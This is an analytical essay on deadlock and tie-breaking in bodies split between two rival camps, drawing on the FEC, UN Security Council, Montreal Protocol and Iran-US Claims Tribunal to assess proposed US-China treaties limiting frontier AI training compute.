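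The FEC had lost its quorum three times before, for five to nine months each time. Its members may stay on after their terms expire, which protects the quorum when a president and the Senate can't agree on replacements, but not when members resign or are fired. Scripps News' *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission* reported that the commission, another bipartisan body, lost its last three members in July 2026, when two were fired and one resigned. Days earlier, the Supreme Court had expanded the president's power to remove such officials. A rule that balances two camps therefore depends on the rules about who can remove members.

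### Vetoes for both camps

The UN Security Council can order sanctions and authorize force, but any permanent member can block either by voting no. The Soviet Union cast about 80 vetoes in the Council's first ten years, and the United States cast none until 1970. The United States could block most proposals without a veto because its allies held enough seats to defeat them. It began to use its veto often once former colonies had joined the UN and changed the majority.

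The Council adopted 646 resolutions by the end of 1989 and almost as many, 638, in the 1990s. The veto rule was the same throughout. The end of the Cold War is the most likely cause of the increase, although the Council also took up many civil wars that it might once have ignored.

Governments sometimes bypassed a deadlock in the UN Security Council. In 1950 the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, adopted a procedure for recommending action when a veto blocks the Council. It used the procedure in 1956, after Britain and France had vetoed resolutions on Suez, and created a peacekeeping force. This worked partly because both superpowers wanted the British and French to leave.

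Khrushchev tried to extend the veto to the UN's staff. In September 1960 he accused the secretary-general, Dag Hammarskjöld, of siding with the West in the Congo, and proposed replacing him with a board of three officials, one each from the Western, communist and neutral countries. Each official would have had a veto, so the neutral one could not have broken ties between the other two.

In March 1961 Soviet negotiators asked for a similar board to run inspections under a proposed ban on nuclear tests. Britain and the United States refused, because the Soviet member could have stopped an inspection of the Soviet Union.

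Khrushchev told the journalist Walter Lippmann that there were neutral countries but no neutral men. Hammarskjöld replied in a lecture at Oxford that an official can't avoid having sympathies but can keep them from influencing his actions, as judges must. After Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash, the Soviet Union dropped its proposal to replace the UN Secretary-General with three people and joined the other governments in choosing U Thant of Burma. It could accept a single Secretary-General because it could veto any candidate. Thant helped mediate the Cuban missile crisis the next year.

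### Separate majorities

The members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers, and the decision binds even those that voted against it. The 1987 treaty required a two-thirds vote from members that together accounted for at least half of the members' consumption of the chemicals, which favored rich countries. In 1990 the members agreed to replace the consumption requirement with separate majorities of developing and developed countries. Roughly three-quarters of the members are developing countries, so without this rule they could outvote the developed countries. A single government still can't block a decision, because a camp blocks only when at least half of its voting members refuse.

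The members have tightened the limits several times without holding such a vote, by negotiating until nobody objected. The rule may have helped, since a government that expects to lose a vote has a reason to settle. But a fund also paid developing countries' extra costs, members restricted trade in the chemicals with outsiders, and companies found substitutes. Adding a new group of chemicals, the hydrofluorocarbons used in refrigeration, was harder. Members first proposed this in 2009, and several governments, including India's, held up agreement until 2016.

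The Northern Ireland Assembly uses a similar rule but has a much worse record. Its members register as unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, as nationalists, who want a united Ireland, or as "other". Thirty members can demand a cross-community vote on almost any question. In November 2015, the Assembly voted 53–52 for same-sex marriage, but the measure failed because unionists had demanded a cross-community vote.

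In Northern Ireland, walkouts did more damage than blocked votes. Two leaders, one from each camp, head the government jointly, and if either resigns, the other loses office too. Northern Ireland had no working government for about ten of the 24 years between December 1999 and February 2024. The longest gap ran from October 2002 to May 2007. Civil servants kept departments running and the British government passed budgets, which protected the public but also made it easier for a party to leave.

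Northern Ireland's cross-community rule gives members who belong to neither camp less influence, because these "other" members count toward the total but not toward either camp's share. Even so, in 2010 the two camps gave the justice ministry to David Ford, whose Alliance Party belongs to neither, because they didn't trust each other with it.

### Judges from third countries

Iran and the United States had no diplomatic relations when they agreed to create their claims tribunal in January 1981. The agreement, which Algeria mediated, also freed American hostages in Tehran. Each government appoints three judges, and those six choose three more from other countries. If the six can't agree, an outside appointing authority chooses. Panels of three heard most cases, each with one judge appointed by Iran, one appointed by the United States and one from another country.

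A neutral judge still needed one other judge's vote. Howard Holtzmann, an American judge, explained in an early case that he was joining an award he considered too small because otherwise there might be no award. The neutral judge could therefore move the result toward the middle but couldn't ignore both sides.

In September 1984 two Iranian judges on the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal physically attacked a Swedish colleague, Nils Mangård. The tribunal suspended its work, and Iran replaced both men. It went on to finish nearly all of its several thousand private claims and awarded American claimants more than $2 billion. Iran couldn't avoid paying by walking out, because part of its frozen money was held in an account reserved for awards. The claimants couldn't take their cases back to American courts.

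### Neutrals that each side picked for itself

The Korean armistice of July 1953 banned both sides from bringing in additional troops and weapons, and set up the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check that they complied. "Neutral" meant only that a country's forces hadn't fought in Korea. The UN side named Sweden and Switzerland, and the communist side, which had also wanted the Soviet Union, named Poland and Czechoslovakia.

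The inspection teams had equal numbers from each pair, so they split evenly over whether to look into alleged violations. The UN side complained that its opponents were bringing in aircraft while the Polish and Czechoslovak inspectors blocked investigations. In 1956 it made the inspectors leave the South's ports, and in 1957 it announced that it would no longer follow the limit on new weapons. The commission and the ceasefire survived, but the two armies avoided fighting mostly because they feared another war.

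A second body took charge of more than 22,000 prisoners who refused to go home. It had the same four countries as members, plus India as chair, and it decided by majority, so India could break a tie. It finished its work by early 1954, although most of the prisoners never heard the appeals their governments had hoped to make. This is the closest these bodies come to a controlled comparison, but it is imperfect because holding prisoners for a few months is easier than policing two armies indefinitely.

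### A public majority

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, addresses a different danger, that of an industry writing rules to suit itself. It requires its board to have more public governors than industry ones. If the industry governors split into two camps of five, neither camp could pass or block anything without votes from public governors.

At FINRA, firms of different sizes elect seven of the ten industry governors, but the board itself appoints the public governors. A camp that controlled the first board could therefore shape the "public" majority for years. This is a risk for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, whose founders all come from one bloc. The Securities and Exchange Commission provides a partial safeguard at FINRA, since it must approve most of FINRA's rule changes and can overturn its penalties. No public count shows how often FINRA's governors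 split by camp, so FINRA's survival is only weak evidence that a public majority can settle a dispute between two hostile camps.

### Why some of these bodies worked

How neutrals are chosen seems to matter most when the body has to judge someone's conduct. In Korea each side chose two friendly countries, so the commission was divided along the same lines as the conflict it was meant to supervise. Iran and the United States had to choose neutrals jointly, and neither could keep the seats empty by refusing. A neutral chosen this way may not be either side's first choice, but both sides have less reason to expect hostile rulings.

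Hostile camps have a reason to agree when failing to agree hurts them both. At the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, delay kept Iran from using its money and kept American claimants waiting. When the FEC deadlocks, it takes no action on a complaint, which suits politicians of both parties because any of them could be the next to face one.

Every other rule is weaker when members can leave without losing much. A Northern Irish party could bring down the government knowing that London would keep schools and hospitals open. By contrast, a broker who leaves FINRA generally has to stop dealing with the public. Walking out also hurt the Soviet Union in 1950, when it was boycotting the Security Council and so couldn't veto the Council's support for South Korea.

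It is less clear that bodies do better at finding facts than at making policy. The Korean commission was given a fact-finding job and failed, while the Montreal Protocol's members made policy and succeeded. But they left the science to separate expert panels, so governments could argue about who should pay without also voting on the state of the ozone layer. AI developers could likewise have one group test whether a model can do something dangerous and another decide how much danger to allow.

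These explanations come from eight designs, one of which was never put into practice, and the advantages tend to occur together. The tribunal, for example, had jointly chosen neutrals, an unpleasant default and an expensive exit, so we can't tell from its record which of these it needed.

### A council of the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty for governments that have concluded that superintelligence is too dangerous to build for now (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). They admit that the political will doesn't yet exist.

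The draft treaty bans training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, a limit slightly below the amount used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need permission. The treaty is governed by an Executive Council, whose first two members are the United States and China. The Council decides by consensus, and either member can veto the decisions of a technical body led by a director-general. If the two disagreed, the outcome would depend on the issue being decided.

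1. **Raising the limit.** One government wants to allow runs of 10^25 operations. The other refuses, so the limit stays at 10^24.
2. **Approving a run.** Inspectors from both governments must approve a run between the two limits in writing, and either can refuse. The run doesn't start. The other government might retaliate by blocking the next run, which would hurt both.
3. **Tightening a limit in an emergency.** The director-general can lower the limit immediately for thirty days. If either government then withholds approval, the old limit returns.
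4. **Filling the top job.** The two governments appoint the director-general for four years. If they can't agree on a successor, the post could fall vacant.
5. **Paying for the work.** They must also agree on a budget, and the article that sets up the council doesn't provide for last year's budget to continue.

Deadlock over the rules would therefore mostly preserve restraint, whereas at the FEC it prevents enforcement. Deadlock over appointments and the budget could undo that restraint, because nobody would be left to check the chips. A simple fix would be a clause that keeps the director-general in office and the old budget in force until the two governments agree on replacements.

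The limit would also weaken if nobody could tighten it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of AI by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^25 operations when the treaty begins would need 10^24 about 25 months later. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates as high as a factor of 60, which would shorten this to about seven months. The draft restricts research to slow this progress, but if algorithms kept improving despite the restrictions, a government that wanted more powerful AI could get it by vetoing every reduction in the limit.

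Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, explains why such a mistake would be hard to undo. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and no government could prove to its rival that it had deleted every copy. The FEC, by contrast, can resume enforcing the law once it has enough members.

Inspections pose a special problem for a council of two. The draft takes its surprise inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council votes to stop it. The accuser and the accused can't vote on it. If the United States accused China, a council of those two countries would have nobody left to vote. Adding members under the draft's existing rule wouldn't break other ties, because each new member would also have a veto.

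### An agreement that ends unless the parties renew it

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how a limit on training should end. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed and that a few states with weaker AI programs have not. His recommendation would work like this if the United States and China disagreed:

1. The limit takes effect for five years, while a new organization works out conditions for relaxing it. The conditions must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society.
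2. By the end of the fifth year the organization has proposed its conditions, but it can't impose them. Suppose China accepts them and the United States doesn't.
3. The parties may then agree to extend the limit for two years or to terminate it.
4. If they can't agree on an extension, the five years have run out. Finke doesn't spell out this case, but a fixed term implies that the limit would lapse.

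Under these terms, the government that wants to build faster only has to keep refusing. Developers who expected this could also prepare before the deadline, as Finke acknowledges, so the race might begin before the agreement ended.

Finke argues against letting the new organization decide alone because some parties will think its conditions too lax and others too strict, and a government that can't leave legally may cheat instead. He suggests that agreement among a subset of the parties could be enough to move to the next stage. But that wouldn't settle a dispute between the two leading members unless the others could outvote one of them, and the outvoted power might then withdraw.

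His agreement allows withdrawal after "extraordinary events" with four months' notice. He has in mind an outsider that suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up, and four months is about how long the fastest frontier data center took to build. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of 86 international agreements had a longer notice period.

Earlier treaties suggest that a rival inside the agreement would use the clause too. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and rogue states, not Russian cheating. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still dispute whether it validly left. Finke would omit the clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI.

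Giving notice has one advantage over cheating secretly, because everyone learns at the same time that restraint is ending. Four months' notice might give rivals enough time to respond, but probably not enough to negotiate a replacement agreement.

The two proposals appeal to opposite camps. A government that thinks AI is fairly safe would worry that the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues could bind it for decades, while one that fears AI would worry that Finke's would expire at the worst moment. A compromise could renew the limit automatically every two years unless both leading members agreed to end it, and still let either withdraw with notice. A government could then no longer restart the race just by refusing to vote, and would have to withdraw openly and take the blame.

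### When the tie-breaker becomes the prize

Both of these designs avoid a tie-breaker, and there is a serious argument for doing so. If one person can decide between two camps, each camp will try to control that person, and the fight over the appointment may be as bitter as the dispute the tie-breaker was supposed to settle.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, normally has five members, and no more than three can belong to one party. It can always reach a decision when its seats are full. In November 2026, Democrats boycotted a Senate committee's vote on a nominee who would become the FCC's third Republican, according to TV Technology's *Senate Commerce Committee Approves Thumann Severs for FCC Commissioner*. They objected that Republicans were filling commissions with their own members without also nominating Democrats. A seat on a body that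 decided when companies could release new AI models would matter much more.

A camp that can't get its own candidate into a seat may try to keep the seat empty. The United States thought the World Trade Organization's appeals judges had exceeded their powers, so it blocked new appointments. By December 2019, too few judges remained to hear a case.

But parties can still fight over appointments when a body has no deciding seat. The FEC has none, yet Democratic senators complained in a letter released by Senator Padilla's office (2026) that Trump had nominated only Republicans to its vacancies. *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that former Republican commissioners warned in November that Democrats could block his nominees "indefinitely". The fight there is over the quorum, and denying the commission a quorum can do more harm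 than losing a tie-break.

Designers can also make the seat harder for either camp to capture. Joint selection lets each camp reject a hostile candidate but not install a friendly one. If they can't agree, an outside appointing authority fills the seat. The camps may try to influence that authority instead, but they have less to gain if it serves only as a fallback. Removal should also require both camps to agree. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, for example, requires consensus in its council to recall the director-general.

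Limiting what one tie-breaker can decide would also help. Two AI blocs could agree in advance on a list of twelve neutral experts and draw one at random for each dispute. A bloc that secretly won over two of them would get a friendly expert in only one dispute out of six on average. The expert could decide only whether a model had passed a test, not which test to use or what penalty to impose. A bloc would gain little by capturing a tie-breaker that picks between proposals at random, like the neutral player Farrell and Simcoe describe, except influence over when it acts.

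Both camps have to consent to all of these protections at the start. A bloc that prefers to keep racing can refuse to agree on a list of experts or an appointing authority without losing anything. Iran accepted neutral judges when the United States held billions of dollars of Iranian money. AI developers in 2026 had nothing comparable at stake in a shared body.
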